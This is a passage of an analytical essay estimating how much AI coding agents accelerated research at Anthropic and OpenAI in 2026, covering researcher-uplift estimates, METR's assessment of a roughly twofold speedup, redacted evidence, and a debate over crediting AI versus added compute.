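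Anthropic didn't publish the survey question behind the fourfold figure, so this choice remains open. Greenblatt guessed that serial acceleration at the company in April was about 1.55, or 1.75 for research engineering alone, and believed that the estimates of employees who had thought carefully about the question were closer to 1.5 than to 4. If Greenblatt came to believe the fourfold figure, the Redwood Research essay's median forecast for an AI that fully automates coding would shorten from about four years to 1.3 years.

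Greenblatt would prefer to survey people who understand the different definitions of uplift, even if they aren't a representative sample. That would help with the confusion over definitions, but it might not prevent the error in METR's 2025 trial, where developers misjudged whether AI had helped them with tasks they had just done.

### OpenAI's figures on its agents

OpenAI has published far more detail about how its researchers use AI. Its *Research acceleration* (November 2026) sorts the evidence into inputs, process and outputs.

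Agent use is the main input. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the median researcher's agents used $2,400 of AI a day in October at list prices, 62% more than in September. At that rate, they would use $600,000 over a year of 250 working days. At the 90th percentile, daily use was $23,000, about double the previous month's figure. Emberson's analysis for Epoch AI, *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, also finds a recent doubling time of about a month.

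These sums measure what OpenAI would charge a customer, not what the agents cost it or how much they achieve. Spending can rise because researchers use agents more, switch to more expensive models, or have agents that process more text per task. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports how long agents run, which doesn't depend on prices. Their running time rose elevenfold, to an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. If each of those workdays had produced as much as a human workday, uplift would have been near 7, which no other evidence supports.

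The hundredfold growth in coding inference's share of OpenAI's research compute must have started from 1% or less, since a share can't exceed 100%. This growth matters for the adjustment only once the share is large. If the share went from 0.1% to 10%, an analyst who treated all research compute as experiment compute would overstate the growth in experiment compute by 11% and, with Greenblatt's exponents, understate the growth in uplift by about 8%. If the share went from 0.5% to 50%, the analyst would overstate the growth in experiment compute twofold and understate the growth in uplift by more than 40%.

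OpenAI estimates how often agents finish research tasks without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and for tasks of four to eight hours it rose from 13% to 35%. Part of the rise may come from researchers learning which tasks to delegate. Between August and mid-October, success rates for different types of work ranged from 25% for writing the code that serves models to 79% for monitoring training runs.

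Completion rates are hard to turn into estimates of uplift. An agent that fails half the time can save a lot of work if its failures are easy to spot, but very little if someone has to check everything. In earlier OpenAI data, people had to step in at least once on more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. Agents did little high-level planning. In interviews for the November report, researchers criticised the agents' judgment and credited people with the ideas sampled from GPT-6 Astra's development. For the later GPT-6.2 Astra, though, they said OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped produce key insights about pretraining.

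Anthropic measures how much of its AI research and development is led by AI. The Rundown AI reports that Claude led 26% of this work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Claude leads a task if it completes most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision. Claude itself supplies some of the ratings. If the AI-led work had taken people no time, and AI had not helped with the rest, researchers could have done 1/0.74, or 1.35, times as much work as without AI. Time spent on supervision lowers that number, while AI's help with tasks that people lead raises it.

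The most useful of OpenAI's figures for estimating uplift may be the answers to a hypothetical question. In a survey of 101 people, the median researcher would have given up 40% of their team's headcount, or 30% of its compute, to keep frontier coding agents for three months. If 60% of the team with agents is worth the whole team without them, then 0.6 × U = 1 and U is about 1.7. The answer about compute gives a second equation:

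U^α × 0.7^(1−α) = 1

With U at 1.67, both equations hold when α, the weight on labour, is about 0.41. This is between Greenblatt's 0.55 and the 0.33 from OpenAI's budget. It is one of the few estimates based on researchers' own sense of each input's value.

This estimate is rough because few people have ever had to choose between colleagues, chips and agents, and the two medians may come from different respondents. A manager who had to give up 40% of a team would keep the best researchers, so the lost labour would be less than 40% and the true uplift lower than 1.7. The true uplift would be higher than 1.7 if respondents imagined falling back on older agents rather than having none.

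| Source of the estimate | Researcher uplift | Research speed if labour's weight is 0.55 | Research speed if labour's weight is 0.33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's guess for Anthropic, April 2026 | 1.55 | 1.27× | 1.16× |
| OpenAI researchers' trade-off with headcount | 1.67 | 1.32× | 1.18× |
| Kwa's central estimate for Anthropic, mid-2026 | 2.5 | 1.66× | 1.35× |
| Anthropic staff survey, March 2026 | 4 | 2.14× | 1.58× |

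The estimates cover different companies and months, and uplift was probably rising throughout. Only the staff survey combined with the higher weight on labour implies that AI had doubled the speed of research.

OpenAI's output measures are lines of code changed, experiments run, and scores on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Lines of code have the same weaknesses as at Anthropic. Experiments are closer to research, and the August record in experiments per researcher coincided with the adoption of Codex. But eWeek notes that the compute available to researchers had also grown substantially, so counting all the extra experiments as AI's output would credit AI with the effect of the added compute. The index comes closest to measuring what the research achieved, once an analyst removes the effect of training compute.

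### The figures a full adjustment still needs

Kwa's code figures allow a rough attempt at separating AI's contribution from growth in compute and researchers at Anthropic in the first half of 2026. Uplift grew 1.8-fold in those six months, which raised research effort by 38% under Greenblatt's exponents. Kwa says compute is tripling each year, which adds 28% over six months. If the number of researchers doubles each year, that adds another 21%. On a logarithmic scale, AI would account for about 42% of the growth in effort.

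Some of the missing data would not change the estimate of AI's share much. If researchers had tripled each year and compute had grown fivefold, AI's share would still be about a third. The quality of the code matters more. If uplift had really grown only 1.3-fold, because much of the new code had little value, the share would fall to about a quarter. Anthropic could check this by having people rate how useful a random sample of the code was, without knowing which code AI wrote.

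Growth in research staff is also hard to measure. OpenAI sorts its researchers' contributions by area, and the tally for safety and alignment rose 77% from January to September, partly because of new hires and partly because people moved from other work. People who move into safety research no longer contribute labour to capability progress, but a simple headcount still includes them.

Neither company has published a continuous record that separates experiment compute from inference and final training runs. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that laboratories report how they allocate compute, and includes a snapshot of Anthropic's own allocation. The uplift formula requires the growth of these shares and of total compute, which a single snapshot can't provide. To compare the inputs with software progress, an analyst also needs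 the training compute behind each model and a value of r from before AI did much research.

Companies have a commercial reason to keep some of this evidence secret. Anthropic gave METR access to internal evidence for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which infers uplift from faster progress. But Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

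## METR's 2026 assessment of acceleration at Anthropic

In November 2026 METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI was responsible for most of the increase. METR's staff had seen the kind of internal figures that outsiders lacked when they argued over Mythos Preview. The public evidence points to some acceleration, but it is compatible with anything from almost no change to a near tripling, and most of the evidence for AI's share of the increase remains secret.

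### Access and redactions

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts their effort at about two and a half full-time people. They held around fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI usage. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes METR's own longer list of what it reviewed, which also includes measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning and forecasts for a future model. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

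METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR had also planned to examine how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped this part midway, before METR reached a conclusion. For measuring inputs, this omission matters more than METR's ties to Anthropic, because safety compute does little to raise benchmark scores and an analyst would want to exclude most of it from research effort.

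Anthropic could redact anything not already public, but METR could disclose that a redaction had happened and whether a finding depended on it. According to Bot Mutiny, the evidence METR saw but could not describe includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Without the estimates of algorithmic progress, which are g_A in the uplift formula, readers cannot apply the formula to Anthropic's figures and have to use a benchmark index instead.

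METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own staff and Anthropic's were very unsure about them. Publishing all of the evidence might therefore not have settled the matter.

### How much faster

The main public measurement of the acceleration uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

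This estimate includes models that Anthropic never released. METR dates them by when most employees got access, to put them on the same timeline as the public models. Mowshowitz notes that an earlier estimate, from the system card for one of Anthropic's Haiku models, was about 1.7, and that the newer internal models raised it to 1.9. These models also help to show whether the jump at Mythos Preview was a one-off shift or a lasting change of pace. Later models should stay the same distance above the old trend line if the shift was one-off, and move further above it if the pace changed. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the newer unreleased models made a lasting change look more plausible, which counts against Anthropic's earlier view that Mythos 5 showed only a one-off shift.

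The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is too narrow because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, and not the choice of which models to include or the assumptions behind the scale. One such assumption is how the difficulty of tasks is distributed. Suppose a model solves 80% of a set of tasks and its successor solves 95%. The size of that advance depends on how much harder the tasks the first model failed were than the ones it solved. Under different assumptions of this kind, METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. The problem is getting worse as models approach full marks on Anthropic's benchmarks.

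The estimate also falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggests two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been understated, in which case 1.9 exaggerates the acceleration. Or Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models, in which case the comparison is misleading and 1.9 could be more accurate. METR also warns that Anthropic's progress may have been unusually slow for a period before late 2025, which would make a return to normal look like an acceleration.

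On the public evidence alone, a speedup of 1.4 times is about as defensible as 1.9. METR's overall judgement of "around twice" also draws on the redacted evidence, and not everyone on the team agreed with it. METR says a true figure nearer 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising. The lower figure is at the top of the range that Greenblatt, according to Mowshowitz, had predicted for this year, which was 1.15 to 1.3 times.

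### Training compute, hiring and experiments

METR confidently rules out only one input explanation, faster growth in training compute. This is believable even without the underlying figures. In the example from Anthropic's policy, training compute would have to grow 27-fold a year instead of threefold to double the pace of progress by itself, and METR could hardly have missed growth that fast in the company's internal records.

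Hiring is harder to rule out as an explanation. METR reviewed staffing data, and one of the researchers it interviewed said hiring was probably the biggest factor in the speedup. As a rough calculation, if Anthropic has twice as many researchers as its old hiring trend implied, Greenblatt's weight of 0.55 on labour makes research effort 46% higher. If software normally supplies two-thirds of progress and responds in proportion to effort, overall progress is then about 31% faster, which reaches the bottom of METR's range. To double the pace, Anthropic would need more than five times the researchers that the old trend implied, which is very unlikely.

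On experiment compute, METR apparently reported only that it expected no significant bottleneck over the next twelve months, according to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post. That forecast doesn't show how fast experiment compute has been growing, and Tadepalli argues that its growth could account for much of what METR credits to AI.

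### The 80 percent estimate

METR guesses that AI causes a majority of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80% of the extra speed, which is a smaller share of all progress. If Anthropic used to advance at a rate of 1 and now advances at 2, AI supplies 0.8 of the increase and other factors supply 0.2, so AI is responsible for 40% of current progress. Without AI, the rate would be 1.2, so AI makes Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast. If the true acceleration is only 1.4 times, the same 80% amounts to less than a quarter of current progress.

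These calculations assume that the contributions add. In the research production function they multiply, but the result is similar. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale, it contributes a factor of 1.74 and everything else contributes a factor of 1.15.

The 80% figure applies to October 2026. METR thinks factors other than AI played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025, and Anthropic's code figures support this. By the simple formula in Kwa's note, uplift was about 1.6 in the last quarter of 2025. With a weight of 0.55 on labour, that raises research effort by 29% and overall progress by only about a fifth, which is too little to account for most of a doubling.

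There is little public evidence on AI's role a year later. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they try far more ideas. This is a plausible way for AI to speed up research, but the researcher's account doesn't show by how much. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of model training, though staff described "signs of life". Anthropic employees disagreed on how much of the speedup came from AI.

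*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) points out that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for the 80% estimate. The estimate is a judgement by people who saw far more than anyone else outside the company, and METR calls it substantially uncertain. Public information isn't enough to choose between 80% and, say, 50%.

### From doubled progress to researcher uplift

Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version. Cotra argues in the essay that if AI has roughly doubled Anthropic's overall progress, it must have multiplied researchers' output by much more than two.

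The argument starts from effective compute, whose growth rate is the sum of g_A, for algorithmic efficiency, and g_T, for training compute. If the total doubles while training compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to supply all the extra growth:

new g_A = 2·(g_A + g_T) − g_T = 2·g_A + g_T

Dividing by the old g_A shows that software progress must speed up by a factor of 2 + g_T/g_A. When training compute and efficiency each triple in a normal year, the factor is 3. When software supplies two-thirds of normal progress, as Greenblatt assumes, it is 2.5. These cases match Cotra's range of 2.5 to 3. The essay widens this range to 2 to 3 because the size of the speedup and AI's share of it are uncertain.

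Widening the range downwards makes sense. If AI supplies 80% of a doubling, AI alone raises overall progress by a factor of 1.8, which requires software to speed up only 2.2 to 2.6 times. But the required software speedup could also be above 3. If efficiency normally grows 2.5-fold a year and training compute 4.5-fold, both within the range of published estimates, software has to speed up 3.6 times to double overall progress.

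The next step is to infer labour uplift from software progress. If labour and experiment compute have equal weights and experiment compute follows its previous trend, research effort rises with the square root of uplift. Uplift is therefore the square of the software factor, so a factor of 2 to 3 implies an uplift of 4 to 9.

The general formula is U = f^(1/α), where f is the software factor and α is labour's weight. The table applies it to METR's central estimate and to the two values METR says would not be surprising. In each cell, the lower number applies if software supplies two-thirds of normal progress, and the higher number applies if it supplies half.

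| Labour's weight | Uplift if progress is 1.3× as fast | Uplift if progress is 2× as fast | Uplift if progress is 3× as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 (OpenAI's budget) | 3.1–4.2 | 16–28 | 67–131 |
| 0.5 (Cotra) | 2.1–2.6 | 6.3–9.0 | 16–25 |
| 0.55 (Greenblatt) | 2.0–2.4 | 5.3–7.4 | 12–19 |
| 0.7 | 1.7–2.0 | 3.7–4.8 | 7.2–10 |

The uncertainty about the acceleration matters as much as the uncertainty about the weight. If the acceleration is at the bottom of METR's range, an uplift of about 2 is enough to produce it under equal weights, which is less than Kwa inferred from code alone for mid-2026. With the weight suggested by OpenAI's spending, a doubling would take an uplift of at least 16, more than even Anthropic's staff have reported. So a low weight on labour is hard to reconcile with the view that AI caused most of a full doubling.

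The formula also assumes that compute and labour can substitute for each other fairly easily. If the elasticity of substitution were about 0.7, as economists find in American manufacturing, making software progress 2.5 times as fast would take an uplift of about 12 instead of 6.3. At an elasticity of 0.5, no uplift would be enough, because even infinitely productive researchers could only double research effort if compute kept growing as before. If Anthropic has been adding experiment compute faster than before, the required uplifts would be lower.

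Crowding would push them up, but Cotra avoids most of this problem by defining uplift as serial speed, so that a tenfold uplift lets each researcher do ten days of work in one day. That definition makes it reasonable to treat software progress as proportional to research effort, but it also makes a tenfold uplift a very strong claim. Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have sped up research this much by hiring, however many people it added.

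### Why the required uplift keeps rising

An uplift of 4 to 9 would double the pace of progress only at first, because ideas keep getting harder to find. Cotra therefore estimates that doubling the pace after several months of acceleration would take an uplift of about 10, but calls this number very uncertain.

The steady-state equation, g_A = r·g_R, shows how strong this effect is. To keep software progress at f times its old rate, research effort must also grow f times as fast as it used to. If staff and experiment compute keep growing at their old rates, uplift has to supply the difference:

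α·g_U = (f − 1)·g_R

Here g_R is the old growth rate of effort. Suppose efficiency normally triples each year and r is 1, so that g_R is about 1.1 a year. With f = 2.5 and equal weights, uplift must grow at a rate of 3.3 a year, doubling every two and a half months. If r is 2, it must double every five months.

The uplift needed today therefore depends on how long AI has sustained the faster pace. It starts at 6.3 and rises after three months to about 14 if r is 1, or 9 if r is 2. After six months, it is about 32 if r is 1, or 14 if r is 2. These figures assume that AI supplied the whole acceleration from the first day. If AI's contribution instead grew steadily over six months, the uplift needed at the end would be the same as after three months of the full contribution. Cotra's tenfold estimate is reasonable if the returns to research are high or AI's contribution is recent, but too low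 if AI has sustained a full doubling for six months with r near 1.

Measured uplift appears to be growing more slowly than a permanent doubling of the rate of progress would require. Kwa's code figures imply that uplift grew about 1.8-fold in the first half of 2026, and METR's pilot experiment gave a similar figure for the step from Opus 4.6 to Fable 5. If uplift kept growing 1.8-fold every six months, overall progress would eventually settle at about 1.4 times the old rate if r is 1, or 1.7 times if r is 2. The rate could still double temporarily before falling back towards those levels.

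This bears on the essay's larger claim that the acceleration could compound, and that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR found nothing obvious that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, a finding that *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) emphasises. This supports the possibility of compounding. But for the acceleration to compound, AI must improve fast enough to more than offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas, and a single year of doubled progress is too short to show that it can.

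### Comparing the estimate with what staff report

Cotra observes that the tenfold estimate lines up surprisingly well with reports from Anthropic's staff, who put their uplift at about twelvefold. This agreement is weaker support than it appears. Brinsa explains that the staff figure comes from informal polls on the company's Slack, where employees used emoji reactions to estimate how much faster Anthropic's most capable internal model made them at their own work in October. METR treated the answers as very loose evidence.

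Like the researcher with the dashboards, staff may have counted time saved on tasks they would never have attempted without AI. The polls were also about the best model available in October, which cannot have caused progress earlier in the year.

In the spring, Greenblatt guessed that uplift at Anthropic was about 1.55 when staff were reporting 4. If staff exaggerated by the same proportion in October, the 12 they reported then corresponds to a true uplift of about 4.7. Extending Kwa's central estimate of 2.5 from mid-2026 at its earlier rate of growth gives about 4 by October.

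An uplift of 4 to 5 is well below 10, but it would be enough to produce roughly the acceleration that METR attributes to AI. With Greenblatt's weight of 0.55 and software supplying two-thirds of normal progress, overall progress would be 1.8 to 1.9 times as fast, before ideas get harder to find. With a weight of 0.33, an uplift of 4 would make overall progress only 1.4 times as fast. Both corrections are crude, and Greenblatt's spring guess may have been too low, given how little acceleration Greenblatt expected this year. Still, the corrections suggest that METR's conclusion about AI does not depend on a tenfold uplift, at least for a short period.

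### Whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold

Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at a doubling of the usual pace of progress, if AI is plausibly the cause of much of it. In its public Risk Report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up progress significantly, but by less than a factor of two. According to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic also became less confident in this assessment because its most concrete task-based tests had begun to saturate.

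The private version, which METR read, was less definite. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but that an overall figure above 2 seemed plausible. METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in this version implied a pace 1.97 times as fast. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

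METR published *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) alongside the main assessment. The review agrees with Anthropic's August report that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thinks it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra goes further and reads the main assessment as evidence that Anthropic has crossed it. Anthropic had told investors in its November listing documents that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

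Part of the disagreement may come from using different baselines. Anthropic's public statement in August was about how much faster AI makes its research, while the threshold is about the pace of progress relative to the past. If METR is right that progress has doubled and that AI supplies 80% of the increase, AI makes Anthropic only 1.7 times as fast as it would be without it. The company could then truthfully deny that AI has doubled its speed even after progress had passed the threshold.

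A different baseline could instead lower the ratio. The policy requires a comparison with Anthropic's fastest sustained pace, but METR calculated its ratio of 1.9 against the average pace from March 2024 to October 2025, part of which may have been unusually slow. If the fastest sustained pace was 20% above that average, the ratio falls to about 1.6, and Anthropic had not yet doubled its pace. The policy also requires that the trend seem likely to lead to further acceleration. METR's public conclusion supports this, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks behind that conclusion.

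Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the policy, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up the company's research, though it was hard to state exactly how much. He acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that other laboratories could learn from the redacted details how to go faster.

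## Who gets the credit for compute bought because of AI

METR credits AI with about 80% of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. On 28 November 2026, three weeks after METR published that estimate, Tadepalli argued that much of the credit belongs to compute. If AI makes researchers more productive, a laboratory has good reason to buy more compute for their experiments, and the extra compute also speeds up research. Tadepalli infers the purchases from Anthropic's incentives, because nobody outside the company knows how fast its experiment compute has grown.

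### Splitting the acceleration 55 to 45

Tadepalli uses Greenblatt's exponents, 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute. Suppose that AI multiplies researchers' output by K and the laboratory responds by multiplying its experiment compute by K as well. Research effort then rises by:

K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K

If K is 4, AI's direct help raises effort 2.1-fold and the extra compute raises it another 1.9-fold. On a logarithmic scale, AI's direct help accounts for 55% of the gain and the extra compute for 45%. According to Barlark's summary, Tadepalli applies this split to METR's 80%, which attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI's direct help and 36% to the extra compute. The remaining 20% comes from other causes.

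This calculation assumes that METR's 80% already includes the extra compute. If it covered only AI's direct help, and compute had expanded in full proportion, compute would account for another 65% and the total would be well over 100%. So either METR counted the extra compute as part of AI's contribution, or it believed experiment compute had risen much less than Tadepalli expects. Tadepalli charitably reads METR as having counted it, because the extra compute was worth buying only once AI had arrived. Outsiders can't check this against METR's redacted reasons, and METR does not appear to have replied publicly.

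### How much compute a laboratory would add

A laboratory that wants to make the most of its researchers should keep buying compute until the last unit adds only as much value as it costs. Suppose that each unit of research effort is worth v dollars and each unit of compute costs p dollars. With U for researcher uplift, L for the number of researchers and E for experiment compute, the laboratory stops buying when:

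0.45 · v · (U·L/E)^0.55 = p

If v, p and L stay the same, the ratio U/E must too, so when U rises by K, E must also rise by K. This holds for any function in which doubling both inputs doubles research effort, not only Cobb-Douglas, because the value of another chip then depends only on the ratio of the inputs. Since that ratio doesn't change, the 55–45 split doesn't either.

The derivation holds headcount fixed, which for a growing company means assuming that AI doesn't change how many researchers it hires. Without a limit like this, a company that could hire equally good people at a constant wage would never have a reason to stop expanding.

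The answer changes if the research budget is fixed. Under Greenblatt's exponents, a cost-minimising laboratory always spends 45% of its budget on compute, however productive its researchers become. AI therefore does not change how much compute the laboratory buys, and METR's 80% would need no correction.

Anthropic's budget is much closer to being flexible. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) identifies nearly $50 billion of debt behind infrastructure that the company announced when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Lenders arranged much of it before revenue rose to more than $47 billion by May 2026. A company that can borrow on that scale can buy more compute when its researchers want to run more experiments.

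Compute growth supports Tadepalli's argument only if it exceeds the old trend, though, because METR measured an acceleration. Anthropic's compute bill was $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, and Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third. If the two figures cover the same costs, spending rose by almost 80% in one quarter, compared with about 41% at a steady fourfold a year. A jump of this kind would follow from Tadepalli's argument, but the figures include chips that serve customers, and customer demand was also soaring.

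The derivation also assumes that the value of progress is linear, so that twice as much research effort is worth twice as much money. If doubling the effort is worth less than that, the laboratory may prefer to use some of AI's help to save money. Epoch AI describes a similar contrast in other markets, where more efficient use of water has often increased total consumption, while better fuel economy in cars has mostly reduced costs.

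If the value of research effort grows as R^v, AI's direct share of the combined gain is 1 − 0.45v. The share is 55% when v is 1 and about 78% when v is 0.5. In a close race, where a small lead is worth a great deal, v could be above 1. Compute would then rise by more than K, and AI's direct share would be below 55%.

### When extra compute gets more expensive

Tadepalli acknowledges that compute probably doesn't have a constant price. Suppose instead that the cost of the last unit rises as E^η. With η = 1, for example, the cost doubles each time compute doubles. Putting this in place of the constant price gives:

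E rises by K^[0.55/(0.55 + η)]

AI's direct share = (0.55 + η)/(1 + η)

The table shows how the answers change. The last column follows Tadepalli in leaving 20% of the acceleration to other causes.

| Cost of the last unit when compute doubles | Increase in compute after a fourfold uplift | AI's share of the gain from AI and compute | AI's share of the whole acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 4.0× | 55% | 44% |
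| 15% higher | 2.8× | 63% | 50% |
| 50% higher | 2.0× | 72% | 57% |
| 2× | 1.6× | 78% | 62% |
| 2.4× | 1.5× | 80% | 64% |
| 4× | 1.3× | 85% | 68% |

By Tadepalli's numbers, as Barlark reports them, AI's direct share reaches 80% only if the marginal cost rises about 2.5 times with each doubling (the formula gives 2.4). That is 80% of the gain from AI and compute together, which excludes hiring and all other causes. If those other causes account for 20% of the total gain, AI's direct share of the total reaches 80% only if compute doesn't respond at all.

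The table gives less support to Tadepalli's headline claim that AI's share is below 50%, because a 15% rise in marginal cost per doubling is enough to bring the share up to half. The claim that AI's direct share is below 80% is much safer.

Borrowing costs alone would not make the marginal cost of compute rise steeply. In the largest deal that Epoch AI describes, most lenders have a guarantee from the chip company Broadcom and charge 5.75%. Those without a guarantee, who are also repaid last, charge 8.5%. On a five-year loan repaid in equal instalments, the higher rate adds only about 8% to the yearly payments. Epoch AI estimates that most of the world's AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier AI, so one laboratory may also be able to buy more without raising the world price much.

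Time is a bigger obstacle. The lenders in that deal release their money in about 16 stages over a little more than a year, as the hardware arrives. A laboratory that wants more experiments sooner has to take chips from customers or final training runs. If research already uses 40% of its chips, doubling that would leave only 20% for everything else, and the lost revenue would be severe. So the marginal cost of compute probably rises steeply with the amount used when a laboratory has only a few months to adjust, and much less steeply when it has a few years. AI's direct share would start high and fall as the new chips arrived.

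### Slow adjustment and complementary inputs

Even without rising costs, Anthropic may have been slow to adjust its experiment compute. Tadepalli calculates that AI would deserve 80% of the credit only if the company had made less than a third of the best adjustment after a full year. With a fourfold uplift, for example, experiment compute would have risen to only 1.5 times its trend, instead of four times. Tadepalli would be "shocked" if frontier laboratories were not thinking every month about how to allocate compute.

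That is a good argument against a very slow response, but even a short delay would matter. Suppose uplift has reached 4 after growing 1.8-fold every six months, the rate Anthropic's code output implied for early 2026. If compute lags uplift by six months, it has risen only 2.2-fold above trend. AI's direct share of the acceleration is then about 54% instead of 44%.

One Anthropic researcher told METR that they were "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code." The remark fits Tadepalli's view that AI increases the demand for compute. It also suggests that compute had not caught up with that demand. If it had, compute would be no scarcer, relative to what researchers can do, than it was before AI. METR expected no significant bottleneck in experiment compute over the following year, which Tadepalli explains by Anthropic's ability to buy more.

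If labour and compute are complements, each chip gains more value when researchers speed up, so the laboratory is willing to pay more for it. For small changes, the effect is to multiply η by the elasticity of substitution, σ:

AI's direct share = (0.55 + σ·η)/(1 + σ·η)

At an elasticity of 0.5, the marginal cost would have to rise 5.7 times per doubling, rather than 2.4 times, for AI to reach 80% of the combined gain. Tadepalli finds that when the inputs are complements, AI's share stays under 75% even if the cost quadruples. The formula gives 78% for that case at an elasticity of 0.5, but a large uplift makes labour abundant, which reduces labour's weight. After a fourfold uplift, AI's share is about 72% if any gain that requires both inputs is split equally between them.

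Changing the weights doesn't easily restore METR's figure either. A weight of 0.9 on labour would raise AI's share of the whole acceleration to 72%, but Tadepalli considers that weight implausible because AI companies spend less on staff than on R&D compute. With full adjustment and the labour weight of 0.33 suggested by OpenAI's budget, AI's direct share would fall to 26%.

A good independent measure of uplift would help settle the matter without assumptions about what Anthropic had an incentive to buy. Doubling overall progress requires a 2.5-fold speedup in software. An uplift of 4, roughly what the corrected October staff polls suggest, supplies a factor of 2.1 by itself. That is 83% of the required gain on a logarithmic scale, which leaves little to attribute to extra compute. If uplift was only 2.5, AI's direct share is 55%, and compute must have risen a good deal or hiring must have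 helped. But if labour has a weight of 0.33, even a fourfold uplift supplies only half the gain.

### What it means to remove AI

METR's and Tadepalli's percentages can both be right because "AI's share" can mean different things. Suppose again that Anthropic's overall progress has doubled from 1 to 2, with AI and the compute bought because of it supplying 0.8 of the increase. Software progress is then 2.5 times as fast as before, but would be only 1.3 times as fast without AI and that compute. With full adjustment, K is 2.5/1.3, or 1.92.

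| Question | Rate of progress without AI | AI's share of the increase |
|---|---|---|
| What if AI stopped helping but Anthropic kept all its chips? | 1.5 | 50% |
| What if AI had never helped, so Anthropic had not bought the extra compute? | 1.2 | 80% |
| How much credit does AI get if the extra compute gets its own share? | – | 44% |

If AI stopped helping tomorrow, the extra chips would still be there, and the remaining researchers would run more experiments than they did before. Progress would fall to about 1.5. If AI had never helped, the chips would have gone elsewhere and progress would be 1.2. The 44% comes from dividing credit on a logarithmic scale, where each input's share is the same whichever one the analyst removes first, and it does not describe any world without AI.

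The 80% figure seems the most natural for a historical account of what caused the acceleration, provided that AI was the reason for buying the compute. Anthropic might have bought some of it anyway, to keep up with competitors or because investors were willing to pay. Any such compute should be counted with the other causes, even if AI later made it more useful.

### Revenue as a second route

AI can also increase research compute by bringing in revenue. When models improve, customers spend more on them, and a laboratory can buy chips with that revenue or by borrowing against expected revenue. Cunningham and colleagues extend their model to include this economic loop, in which higher output finances more compute and data and may relieve bottlenecks in research.

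This route would exist even if AI never helped researchers, because a model built entirely by people could still earn billions in revenue, which could pay for thousands of experiments. To credit AI's research help with compute bought this way, an analyst would have to know how much of the revenue came from improvements that AI made possible. Crediting it with all of the compute would confuse AI's value as a product with its value as a research assistant.

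Revenue also gives the laboratory a larger budget for experiments, but it makes each chip more valuable for serving customers. During a shortage, researchers may get fewer chips even though the company can afford many more. Over a year or two, as suppliers deliver new hardware, the larger budget should have the greater effect.

Both routes affect whether the acceleration could sustain itself. With compute on its old trend, the reported gains in uplift add about 5% to research effort per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, well short of the 15% threshold that Cunningham and colleagues calculate. If compute rises in proportion to uplift, the gains add 9%. To close the remaining gap, revenue would have to pay for roughly 15% more experiment compute per point, on top of that rise. A loop that relied on those purchases would not be self-sustaining in the paper's basic sense, but it could keep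 accelerating as long as suppliers could meet demand.

### Forecasts and limits on compute

A forecaster needs to know how progress responds to better AI, including any compute that a laboratory adds because of it. Cotra's estimate of the required uplift leaves that compute out. Under Greenblatt's weights, doubling overall progress takes an initial uplift of 5.3 without that compute and 2.5 with it.

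The extra compute also raises the long-run forecast. If uplift continues to grow 1.8-fold every six months and compute grows in proportion, overall progress would eventually settle at 1.7 times its old rate if r is 1, or 2.4 times if r is 2. Without the extra compute, those figures would be 1.4 and 1.7. But experiment compute would have to grow 3.2-fold a year on top of its usual growth. For a laboratory that already triples its experiment compute each year, that means almost tenfold growth a year, which could not last long.

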